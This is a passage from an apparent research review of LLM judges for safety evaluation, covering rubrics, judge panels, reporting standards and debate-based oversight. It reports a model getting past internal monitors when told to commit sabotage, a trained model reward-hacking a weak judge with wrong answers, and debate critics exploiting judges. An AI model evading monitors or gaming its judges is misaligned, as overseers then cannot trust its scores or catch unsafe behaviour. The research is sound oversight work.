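Panels explain only a small part of this improvement. In an early trial with three judges, running each one three times with the same rubric reduced flags by about 40%. The same reduction across all 4,002 flags, even with no correct flags lost, would still leave precision at only 1%. Rohlfs and colleagues think the new rubrics mattered most, although they did not test each change separately. They also tuned the judges on the same cases they report and checked the flags more thoroughly after the changes than before.

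These panels are also repeated runs of one model, so they filter out inconsistent verdicts but not systematic errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the responses in the main test set and was the judge for 12 of the 21 kinds of failure. Every run would have missed any problem it can't recognise. The set of severe failures would not reveal those misses, as the team had removed borderline cases from it. Nobody measured how many moderate failures the revised judges miss. MagicSchool can accept this because the flags guide product changes while other safeguards protect students. Rohlfs and colleagues advise against the unanimous rule for front-line moderation. The rule would also be a poor choice for a test of dangerous capabilities, where a miss can make an unsafe model look safe.

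### Judges that check judges

A second-level judge reads the first judge's verdict and reasoning, then corrects any errors it finds. Biskupski and Kleber tried this with six models, each reviewing its own verdicts, and nearly all the results got worse. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost about 0.01 in F1, while Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B lost the most.

The likely reason is that the second reading adds no information. A model that misunderstood an answer the first time still lacks whatever it needed to understand it, and being told to look for errors can lead it to abandon a correct verdict. The experiment doesn't rule out that a different model would do better as the reviewer. MagicSchool's second model rejected most of the reported failures, and later checks on the invented cases suggest that it was largely right. But it read only the reported failures, so it could not find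 any that the first judges had missed.

### The strongest model has no stronger judge

A stronger judge helps with every model except the strongest. The developer of that model can use an older model, a rival's model or the new model itself as the judge. An older model is less capable than the model it judges. A rival's model may be nearly as capable, but Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different providers shared errors about as much as models from the same provider. Using the new model itself removes the capability gap, and frontier models were somewhat better at grading their own olympiad proofs than at writing them. But a model judging its own answer can't supply knowledge that it lacked when it wrote the answer.

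The gap depends on the subject, so the second-best model overall might be the best available judge of chemistry. Finding out would require expert labels in chemistry, and every other field where the new model might be dangerous would need its own expert labels.

Deliberate evasion makes the problem harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when instructed to carry out certain acts of sabotage. Those monitors read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, which is more information than most safety judges are given. Researchers asked for evasion in these tests, so the results do not show how often the model would attempt it unprompted.

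A developer can keep the outputs and score them again once a stronger model exists. That would show how inaccurate the first judge's scores were, but only after the developer had decided to release the model.

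## How much do expert rubrics and reference answers help?

A judge that lacks an expert's knowledge can still use it if the expert writes it down. The expert decides once what a good answer must contain and which mistakes would spoil it, and the judge only has to check each output against that rubric or reference answer. Judges can do this about as consistently as physicians do. This works less well when the instructions conflict with what the judge learned in training, or when the target model writes something the expert did not foresee.

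### From assessing an answer to matching it

One of the 450 questions in *HelpBench*, the test of privacy, safety and security advice, concerns Tor, a network that hides which sites a person visits. The user asks how a bridge (an unlisted way into the network) can hide the use of Tor if governments can look up bridges too. The factual part of the rubric has five criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
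| Says or implies that collecting a full list of bridges is slow or difficult | 5 |
| Says that extra software can disguise Tor traffic | 5 |
| Confirms that governments can obtain and block bridges | 3 |
| Avoids saying that governments can easily block all bridges | 3 |
| Avoids saying that bridges do not hide the use of Tor | 5 |

A judge needs no knowledge of internet censorship to apply these criteria. An answer that meets all of them except the first earns 16 of 21 points, or 76%. A blank answer would earn 8 points, or 38%, because it makes neither mistake. A safety test that used this scoring rule would need to handle refusals separately, as StrongREJECT does.

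A reference answer works similarly, but the judge compares the output with a complete answer or document. Reference documents brought o3 closer to the experts in the cybersecurity study described earlier. The judge still needs some knowledge to recognise the same fact in different words or the same quantity in different units.

### How experts write and test a rubric

For each HelpBench question, a researcher with more than ten years' experience in the field drafted the factual criteria. The researcher saw two sample answers from current models and could consult product documentation, test the advice and start from a draft by Gemini 2.5 Flash. A second expert then checked the rubric and often changed it extensively. The team also compared rubrics for similar questions so that the same advice would earn the same credit.

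The first researcher then used the rubric to score one randomly chosen answer, and the second checked the scoring. This gave the team 450 expert scores to test the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, against. They had the judge explain each verdict, and reworded any criterion about tone or relevance that it interpreted differently from the researchers. They repeated this until the judge's scores stopped getting closer to the researchers' scores. The final correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85 overall, and higher on factual criteria than on delivery. Because the team tuned the wording to raise this correlation, it would probably be a little lower on new questions.

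HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, applies the same idea on a larger scale, with 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarise clinical evidence, HealthBench's GPT-4.1 grader had a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians, close to the physicians' agreement with each other. Macro F1 averages a grader's F1 scores for met and unmet criteria, so a grader can't do well by marking everything as met.

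*MeditronFO* (2026), a project to build medical language models, repeated the check with a smaller open model, Gemma 4 31B, as the judge. The test set contains 29,511 decisions about whether a reply met a criterion, each labelled by two to five physicians. Gemma's macro F1 was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for a physician measured against the other physicians. The judge therefore agreed with the physicians as well as they agreed with each other, though neither score is high, given a maximum of 1. The test set also covers only HealthBench's "consensus" criteria, not the thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

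A fixed rubric does not remove the judge's influence on the score. The MeditronFO team graded the model gpt-oss-120b and compared their scores with OpenAI's published scores. On the consensus criteria, their grader's scores were 6.4 points lower. On the full set, however, they scored the model higher at its lowest reasoning effort than OpenAI scored it at its highest, so no single adjustment could make the two sets of scores comparable.

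People also apply the same rubric less consistently to some models' answers than to others. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians each made 82,500 decisions about the same answers from 11 models. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, fell below 0.6 on 5% to 7% of cases for the three models with the best agreement, but on 29% for Claude Opus 4.6. The figures don't show whether those answers were more advanced, longer or just worded differently.

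### How accurate is a judge with an expert rubric?

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, compared judges with biologists. The material was 48 answers about laboratory techniques, each with its own rubric of 1 to 22 criteria, and the average grade from three biologists with doctorates served as the correct one. Three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded the same answers using the same rubrics. The table shows how far each grader was from the biologists on average, as a percentage of the scale:

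| Grader | Whole rubric at once | One criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| Research assistants | 18.7% | not tested |

Given the whole rubric at once, GPT-4.1 was at least as accurate as the research assistants, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Its lead was not statistically significant after accounting for differences between individual graders. Checking one criterion at a time seemed to help the smaller models, although most differences were within the margin of error.

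More detailed instructions could make the judges much worse. When a model rewrote the HarmBench grading rubric with more detail, GPT-4.1's average error rose from 10% to 44% of the scale. HelpBench also used a model for drafting, but experts then checked and rewrote the drafts.

We can learn little from these results about judging a stronger model, because the biology answers came from Mistral 7B, which is weaker than the judges. In an earlier RAND study, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that a judge with a rubric reached parity with experts, but they described that result as preliminary and called for a more rigorous test. The FUSE study, which provides the best evidence on a weak judge scoring strong models, is less encouraging, because a written scale did not bring GPT-4o-mini's scores close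 to the experts'.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

Readers can judge a rubric-based score only if they know who wrote the rubric and how accurately the grader applied it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard, written with advice from 23 experts, for chemical and biological benchmarks. These benchmarks test whether a model has dangerous knowledge, so the grader scores correctness. If the grader fails to credit correct answers, the model looks less dangerous than it is.

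STREAM asks developers to state who wrote the grading criteria, what qualified them to do so and whether anyone checked the result. The other requirements depend on who does the grading:

| If people grade | If a model grades |
|---|---|
| How many graders, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them | Which model, and any changes made to it |
| The instructions, whether grading was blind, how many people graded each answer and how they settled disagreements | The instructions, an example prompt and how the developer combined repeated grades |
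| How much the graders agreed | How much the model agreed with people or another automated grader, and on what sample |

McCaslin and colleagues give reasons for each item. Low agreement among graders can point to vague instructions, borderline answers or real uncertainty in the field. How disagreements are settled affects the scores, because a majority vote can suppress a legitimate dissenting view and a single arbiter can have too much influence. The grading model matters partly because some models favour answers from their own family. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers withhold sensitive details if an independent party sees those details and vouches for them in the report.

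The standard covers only reporting, so a flawed test can still comply with it. A developer that never compared its automated grader with human graders can get full credit on that item by briefly explaining why not.

Small details of scoring can change a conclusion. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give the example of a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% when OpenAI asked for one correct option per question. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, required every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden the newer model's improvement.

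Reed and colleagues, who also helped write STREAM, checked three reports from spring 2025 against it. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. All three missed the same seven criteria, including giving an example question and saying what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

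The developers wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them for being unusually detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists "high level of detail" for Anthropic's chemical and biological testing and "none" for DeepSeek's. No published study appears to have repeated the STREAM comparison with 2026 reports. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time, though the GPT-6 Astra card still doesn't name all of its graders.

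### Judges that keep to their own definitions

A rubric helps only if the judge follows it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tested whether 13 judges use the information and definitions in their prompts. In most experiments the judges assessed users' requests, but the results were similar for models' responses.

Giving the judges facts they didn't already know helped somewhat. One test used 194 requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, around when most judges' training data ends. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. Such explanations gave no consistent benefit on a multilingual set whose local references most judges probably knew already. Irrelevant explanations did little harm.

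New definitions of harm had much less effect. One altered policy treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. On the multilingual set, these policies required changing more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%, so they made at most a third of the required changes. Under the original policy, the judges were equally accurate with or without the definition, so an ordinary accuracy test can't show whether a judge uses the definition it is given.

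The judges could understand the altered policies. When the researchers kept the same categories but asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often, though still not often enough. The word "unsafe" seems to trigger the definition the judges learned in training.

When the judge has no firm belief about the subject, a technical rubric is more like an explanation of an unfamiliar term than a new definition of harm. A judge that wrongly believes a method doesn't work might overrule an expert's statement that it does, but the study did not test this.

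### Rules in a long list

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found that a judge may apply a rule differently when the rule appears among others (*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*). They gave six judges 500 exchanges between users and AI systems and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. Each judge assessed every exchange against all the rules together and against each rule separately.

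In one exchange, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the AI replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. When given only the rule against regulated advice, Claude Haiku 5.5 marked the reply as a violation, but it found no violation when given all 57 rules.

Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules produced significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and in nearly all of these cases the judge was more lenient when the rule was in the list. Many of the largest differences were for style rules, such as being concise or warm, but judges were also more lenient on rules about preventing imminent harm and staying within an agreed scope of action.

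Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent when its verdict on the whole list of rules differs from the verdict implied by its separate checks. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of exchanges with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Some of this rise would happen without any leniency. If a judge wrongly flagged each rule 2% of the time, independently, separate checks of 57 rules would flag 68% of faultless answers. Such accumulated errors can't explain the leniency on individual rules, because there the researchers compared verdicts on the same rule.

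There are no human labels to show which verdict was right. A judge that reads one rule at a time may be too strict, and the rest of the list may give it useful context. The result is still a problem for safety scoring, because the measured violation rate depends on how many other rules the developer put in the prompt.

Asking judges for a verdict on each rule before an overall verdict reduced inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two. Training worked better, cutting Gemma 4 31B's inconsistency rate from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules also helped. The two best rewritten lists stated which rules took priority. They removed the judge's inconsistency on about a fifth of all exchanges and introduced new inconsistencies on 4%.

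Splitting a rubric into separate checks does not always improve a judge's scores. In the RAND tests, GPT-4.1's scores were slightly closer to the biologists' when it saw the whole rubric, although those rubrics had at most 22 criteria. Liao and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues (2026) in which separate checks gave better results. Developers can find out which method works better for their own judge by trying both on a sample that experts have graded.

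### What the experts did not foresee

Even a judge that applied a rubric perfectly would make errors where the rubric is incomplete. It would give no points for a correct method that the rubric omits in a test of dangerous knowledge, and it would not flag an unlisted dangerous detail in a test of harmful output. Both errors make the tested model look safer than it is. If an answer contains a mistake that the rubric doesn't anticipate, the judge may credit an answer that would not work, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

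These gaps could distort comparisons between models, just as a judge's own misses can. If a newer model uses methods that the rubric's writers hadn't considered, the rubric will cover less of its harmful output, and even a perfect judge could make it look safer than an older model that produces less.

Target models now outscore specialists on some tests of expert knowledge. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that it outscored every human expert on the organisation's question-based biology tests. Experts writing a rubric have more time than experts taking a test and can look things up, so the result doesn't prove that they would overlook what the model knows. No published study appears to have measured how often rubrics omit valid content from a model that knows more than the experts who wrote them.

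Testing a rubric on real answers catches some omissions. McCaslin and colleagues note that Persaud and colleagues found some of their first criteria too rigid and corrected them. But sample answers from existing models may not resemble what the next model writes. If the rubric changes, developers also have to regrade older models' answers before comparing scores.

A general criterion can also catch errors that nobody predicted. *EvidenceAgentBench* describes two medical benchmarks from the company micro1 in which penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the difference between the leading models. A judge can apply such a penalty if it has a source document to check against, but otherwise it needs the knowledge that the rubric was meant to supply.

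### Three ways to use experts' time

Experts can grade every answer, write rubrics for a judge to apply, or review only the cases that the judge finds doubtful. HelpBench's size gives a sense of the costs. Its authors collected five answers to each of 450 questions from 18 models, or 40,500 answers in total. The hours below are illustrative, and assume that grading an answer takes ten minutes, writing and checking a rubric takes two hours, and the judge finds 10% of answers doubtful. The last two rows include a check of 50 randomly chosen answers per model:

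| Experts' task | Hours to set up | Hours per model | Total for 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade everything | 0 | 375 | 6,750 |
| Write rubrics | 900 | 8 | 1,050 |
| Review doubtful cases | 0 | 46 | 825 |

Having experts grade everything is the only option that doesn't depend on the judge, but it is practical only for small tests and leaves disagreements between experts unresolved. For a single model, writing rubrics would take more than twice as long as grading everything. The time per model falls as more models are tested, and on these assumptions rubrics become more time-efficient than selective review after 24 models. That advantage shrinks if experts have to keep revising the rubrics for new models.

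How much expert time selective review takes depends on how many cases are doubtful. Disagreement between judges is a natural way to identify these cases, but the five judges in *AURA-Eval* disagreed on nearly two-thirds of the samples. Reviewing that share would take experts about 250 hours per model instead of 46, only a third less than grading everything.

Answers that all the judges agree on may also need review. In the medical study, a clinician failed some of the replies that all four judges had passed. Experts who read only disputed answers would never see such cases, and judges accept errors most readily when they come from strong models. The random check could find these errors, but 50 answers are too few if the errors are rare. If one undisputed answer in 200 contained harm that every judge had missed, a check of 50 would have a 78% chance of finding no such answers.

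## Does debate between strong models help a weaker judge?

Debate helps some weak judges reject wrong answers in code, logic and mathematics, but no published study appears to have tested whether it helps them score technical harm. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

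### Why an opponent might help

A judge that cannot find a flaw may still recognise it when someone points it out. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a reviewer who can check parts of a claim but not the whole, such as a conference organiser checking a schedule for clashes. If a schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one, a single random check finds the problem 5% of the time. Checking all 20 takes longer and gives the organiser more chances to make a mistake. An organiser with a 2% chance of wrongly failing each requirement would reject about a third of faultless schedules. If an opponent names the broken requirement, the organiser only has to check that one.

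The opponent has to be about as capable as the model that made the claim, or it may not find the flaw either. It also needs an incentive to look for the flaw, which debate provides by rewarding the side that convinces the judge.

In a debate about safety, a critic could argue that a response is harmful and a defender that it isn't. The critic might point out the one dangerous detail in a dull technical passage, which the judge could otherwise miss. If instructions look alarming but leave out a necessary step, the defender might prevent a false alarm by pointing that out.

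All this assumes that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. If a model can attack a correct answer as convincingly as a wrong one, the judge learns nothing from the attack. Theorists have proved that honest debaters have the advantage under certain conditions, but those proofs concern debaters that have already learned their best strategies through training, while most experiments only prompt ordinary models to debate. Theorists also worry that an argument could be too complicated for the judge to tell whether it contains a flaw.

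### Weak judges and strong debaters in 2024

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports the first broad test of debate with models as judges. The test used 128 questions from each of nine datasets, with two possible answers per question. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

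Researchers compared debate with two alternatives. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question that model. In direct answering, the judge answers without help.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. This is a low bar, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The comparison with direct answering is more informative, and it depended on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked:

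| Judge | Debaters can read an article that the judge can't | Judge sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better than direct answering | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

When the debaters had an article, they could help the judge just by quoting it. Every judge did better still when it could read the article itself. A safety judge normally sees the whole response, so the right-hand column is closer to its situation. In that column, only GPT-3.5 clearly benefited from debate.

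The researchers also looked at cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On text questions with no hidden article, that answer was right 84% of the time. Judges noticed wrong choices much more often in debate than in consultancy, but accepted right ones somewhat less often. Because right answers were about five times as common as wrong ones, each percentage point of accuracy lost on right answers cancels about five points gained on wrong ones. Debate can therefore catch more errors without raising overall accuracy.

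All the debaters won more often when arguing for the correct answer, which gives some support to the assumption that truth is easier to defend. However, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' strength when the judge could see everything. The models' training also encouraged honesty, which may have made them worse at defending false answers.

### Critics that know more than the judge

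*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models and let each side choose its position. One model wrote an answer and defended it, while a copy of the same model acted as critic and decided whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the baseline was the same procedure without the critic.

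The table shows how many problems each model solved alone, and how much the critic changed the judge's macro F1, in percentage points:

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debaters solve | Judge solves | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
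| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The gain for Qwen3.5-35B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judging prompt but remained statistically significant.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain which judges benefited. Qwen3-4B was further behind its debaters than Qwen3.5-35B was, and it gained nothing.

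To benefit, the judge also had to check the critic's claims. Reviews of the transcripts showed that gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one. Otherwise it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. The judges that benefited kept checking in at least 91% of correct verdicts. The same two pairs failed both conditions, so the experiment cannot show which matters more, and five pairs are too few for a general rule.

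Where debate helped, it did so mostly by lowering the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. This is encouraging because judges accept wrong answers more often as the model they check gets stronger.

The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain. Adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairs that benefited. For scoring finished outputs, one independent critique may therefore work as well as a full debate and cost less.

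### When debaters train to win

Models trained on a judge's verdicts have an incentive to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this with competition-style mathematics. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family by rewarding it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. The judge never saw the answer key, which the researchers used only for measurement.

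Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it increasingly won the judge's approval with wrong answers. Training a critic alongside the model kept the judge reliable for much longer, and the model kept its accuracy as training continued. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic (74.7%) than without it (72.6%). A model trained directly on the answer key peaked at 77.3%.

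The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials its objections grew longer, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. A 150-word limit prevented this but risked leaving the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

Rebuttals helped when the judge was very weak. With its reasoning turned off and its verdict limited to fewer than 50 words, the judge believed many false accusations from the critic. Letting the first model reply restored accuracy nearly to the level reached with the normal judge. A judge probably needs to hear a reply if it cannot check the critique itself, and may not need one otherwise.

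### Human judges and their prior beliefs

People may judge debates differently from models, and they bring beliefs of their own. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied people who knew that the model they were checking was usually right. They gave 192 participants hard two-option questions, on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it, while the rest only had the discussion.

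Reading both sides made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but it gave no advantage overall. The debate was also limited, because neither side responded to the other. In a second experiment, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues argue that any such procedure should have to do better than simply deferring to the model. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer in the first experiment would have scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. They concluded that part of the gain came from people knowing things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

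*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result for human judges. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants picked which of two statements they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single consultant replaced the debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

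People who judged debates improved by a statistically significant amount, but they started below 50%, so guessing at random would also have improved their score. The percentages suggest that about 92 people judged the debates and 80 the consultancies. With groups of that size, the debate group's final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance.

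Model judges started much higher and gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had groups of judges discuss their verdicts. In groups made up of a single model, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one. In groups of different models, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often, so the results do not show that false claims are generally more persuasive.

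Rhetorical style can also affect who wins a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then changed one side's rhetorical style without changing the facts of the story. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

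If the true side would normally win 60% of debates, a shift of that size would lower its win rate to about 51% when only the false side used the style. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only versions that had already swayed at least one model judge. The result still shows that style can cancel a small advantage for the truth.

### How oversight scales with the capability gap

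These experiments test particular pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how success changes with the size of the gap. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to get past it, and rate both players on the Elo scale from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

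where the gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. Equal players each win half the time. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins 1 in 11 games, or about 9%.

Each model has a general rating and a separate rating for each role in each game. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra capability no longer helps. The slope can differ between the overseer and its opponent, so a 400-point gap in general rating may be a larger or smaller gap in the game.

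In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents. As general capability increased, the judges' ratings rose on three of the four datasets, while the debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat. More capable debaters were therefore no better at defeating the judge, partly because the format pits a stronger debater arguing for the wrong answer against a stronger debater arguing for the right one.

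The researchers then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one again once it is trusted. Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates more opportunities to fail. The table applies their formula to a 400-point gap, assuming that one point of general capability adds one point of skill for both sides:

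| | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Even game | 9% | 6% |
| Game that favours the overseer by 400 points | 50% | 58% |

A chain therefore helps only if the game already favours the overseer.

With the best number of steps, debate had an estimated success rate of 51.7% at a 400-point gap. The estimates for the other three games (finding a hidden enemy in the party game Mafia, spotting sabotaged code and containing an AI in a simulated escape) were between 9.4% and 13.5%. The rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger.

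Debate looks much better than the other games mainly because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, so a success rate of 51.7% is barely above guessing. That rate is also an extrapolation, since the general ratings of the models that Engels and colleagues tested spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. The debates used 20 questions from each dataset, so the fitted lines are uncertain even within that range.

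### Small models debating safety verdicts

In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) used debate to score the harmfulness of model responses. They tried to jailbreak 11 target models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected 11,100 responses. People rated each response from 1 (completely safe) to 10 (direct, detailed help with something harmful).

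Their system first screens out clear refusals, picks the five aspects of safety most relevant to the case, and removes meaningless text from the response. A critic then argues that the response is unsafe and a defender disputes this, both keeping to the five aspects. Finally, a judge reads the exchange and gives a score. The same small model plays all three roles.

The table shows each judge's kappa against the human labels on whether the attack succeeded, and its cost at mid-2025 prices:

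| Judge | Kappa | Cost per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no debate | 0.57 | $1.24 |
| Qwen3-14B, one round | 0.70 | $2.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, three rounds | 0.73 | $4.13 |
| GPT-4o, single verdict | 0.76 | $9.03 |

Three rounds of debate closed most of the gap between the weaker judge and GPT-4o at less than half the price. The first round produced about three-quarters of the gain, and a fourth and fifth round slightly reduced agreement. At these prices, scoring the 7.1 million responses in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* would cost about $2,900 with three rounds of debate and $6,400 with GPT-4o.

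The extra spending alone does not explain the improvement. JailJudge, an older procedure that also uses several copies of a model, reached a kappa of only 0.55 with Qwen3-14B at about the same cost as three rounds of debate. Lin and colleagues did not test whether one copy of the model could achieve a similar gain by reasoning for longer.

The comparison with GPT-4o may also be a little unfair to the small models. Responses got a second review if the first human score differed by more than two points from the score of GPT-4o or a DeepSeek judge, or if those two judges differed that much from each other. The second reviewers did not see the models' scores. But when GPT-4o made the same error as the first human reviewer, the response was less likely to be reviewed again, so some of GPT-4o's mistakes may have counted as correct.

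The debaters in this study were no stronger than the judge, so the gain cannot come from knowledge that the judge lacked. It more likely comes from arguing both sides, which makes the model pay attention to things it would overlook in a single reading. This result seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge. The findings may differ because deciding whether a response helps an attacker depends more on careful reading, and less on solving a hard problem, than deciding whether a program is correct.

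A method that improves attention could reduce a judge's errors in recognising compliance, but it cannot show whether an unfamiliar chemical procedure works if none of the three copies has that information.

### Accepting an answer until someone refutes it

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), by Marro, Yu and colleagues, proposes a way to compare models on work that nobody can check in full. An answer counts as correct unless a critic proves a specific error in it. The critic has to supply evidence, such as a counterexample or a faulty line of algebra, that a weaker judge can verify by reading a small part of the answer.

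One experiment tried debate in mathematics with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, along with its own answer. A question was kept only if no other model could show that it was badly posed or that the answer supplied with it was wrong. The other models then answered the question, and the model that wrote it accepted or challenged each answer. The two models could debate a challenge for up to five turns. Other models then judged the challenge, and people decided the cases where those judges disagreed.

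The resulting ranking closely matched the models' results on three recent mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. Replacing the human adjudicators with a single model hardly changed the ranking (the correlation with the human-based ranking was at least 0.98), even when that model was GPT-3.5, the weakest at answering the questions.

This is the best evidence so far that a weak judge can rule on disputes between much stronger models, though it is more about rankings than individual verdicts. The judge never sees an answer that its critic accepts, so a poor judge can affect only the disputed results.

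An answer may also survive because every critic missed its error. To estimate how often this happened, Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for contradictions between surviving answers to the same question, since at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong. It found contradictions in 4.2% of pairs overall, but in at most 0.4% of pairs from frontier models. The low figure for frontier models is only partly reassuring, because they tend to make similar mistakes, and two answers with the same mistake do not contradict each other.

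The method needs errors that a judge can check locally, and Marro and colleagues warn against using it where correctness is subjective. In harm scoring, it would probably do more to reduce false alarms on answers that only sound dangerous than to catch dangerous answers that a judge has passed as harmless. If an answer to a harmful request contains a step that cannot work, a critic can point to that step, and the judge can look it up or run the code. Showing that a set of instructions does work takes longer, because every step has to be right.

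### What a test on expert-level harm would need

The study by Lin and colleagues comes closest to showing that debate improves safety scores, but it used no debater stronger than the judge, and its labels came from a general safety scale rather than from specialists in each subject. The experiments with stronger debaters used code, puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning when there is no objective answer to check.

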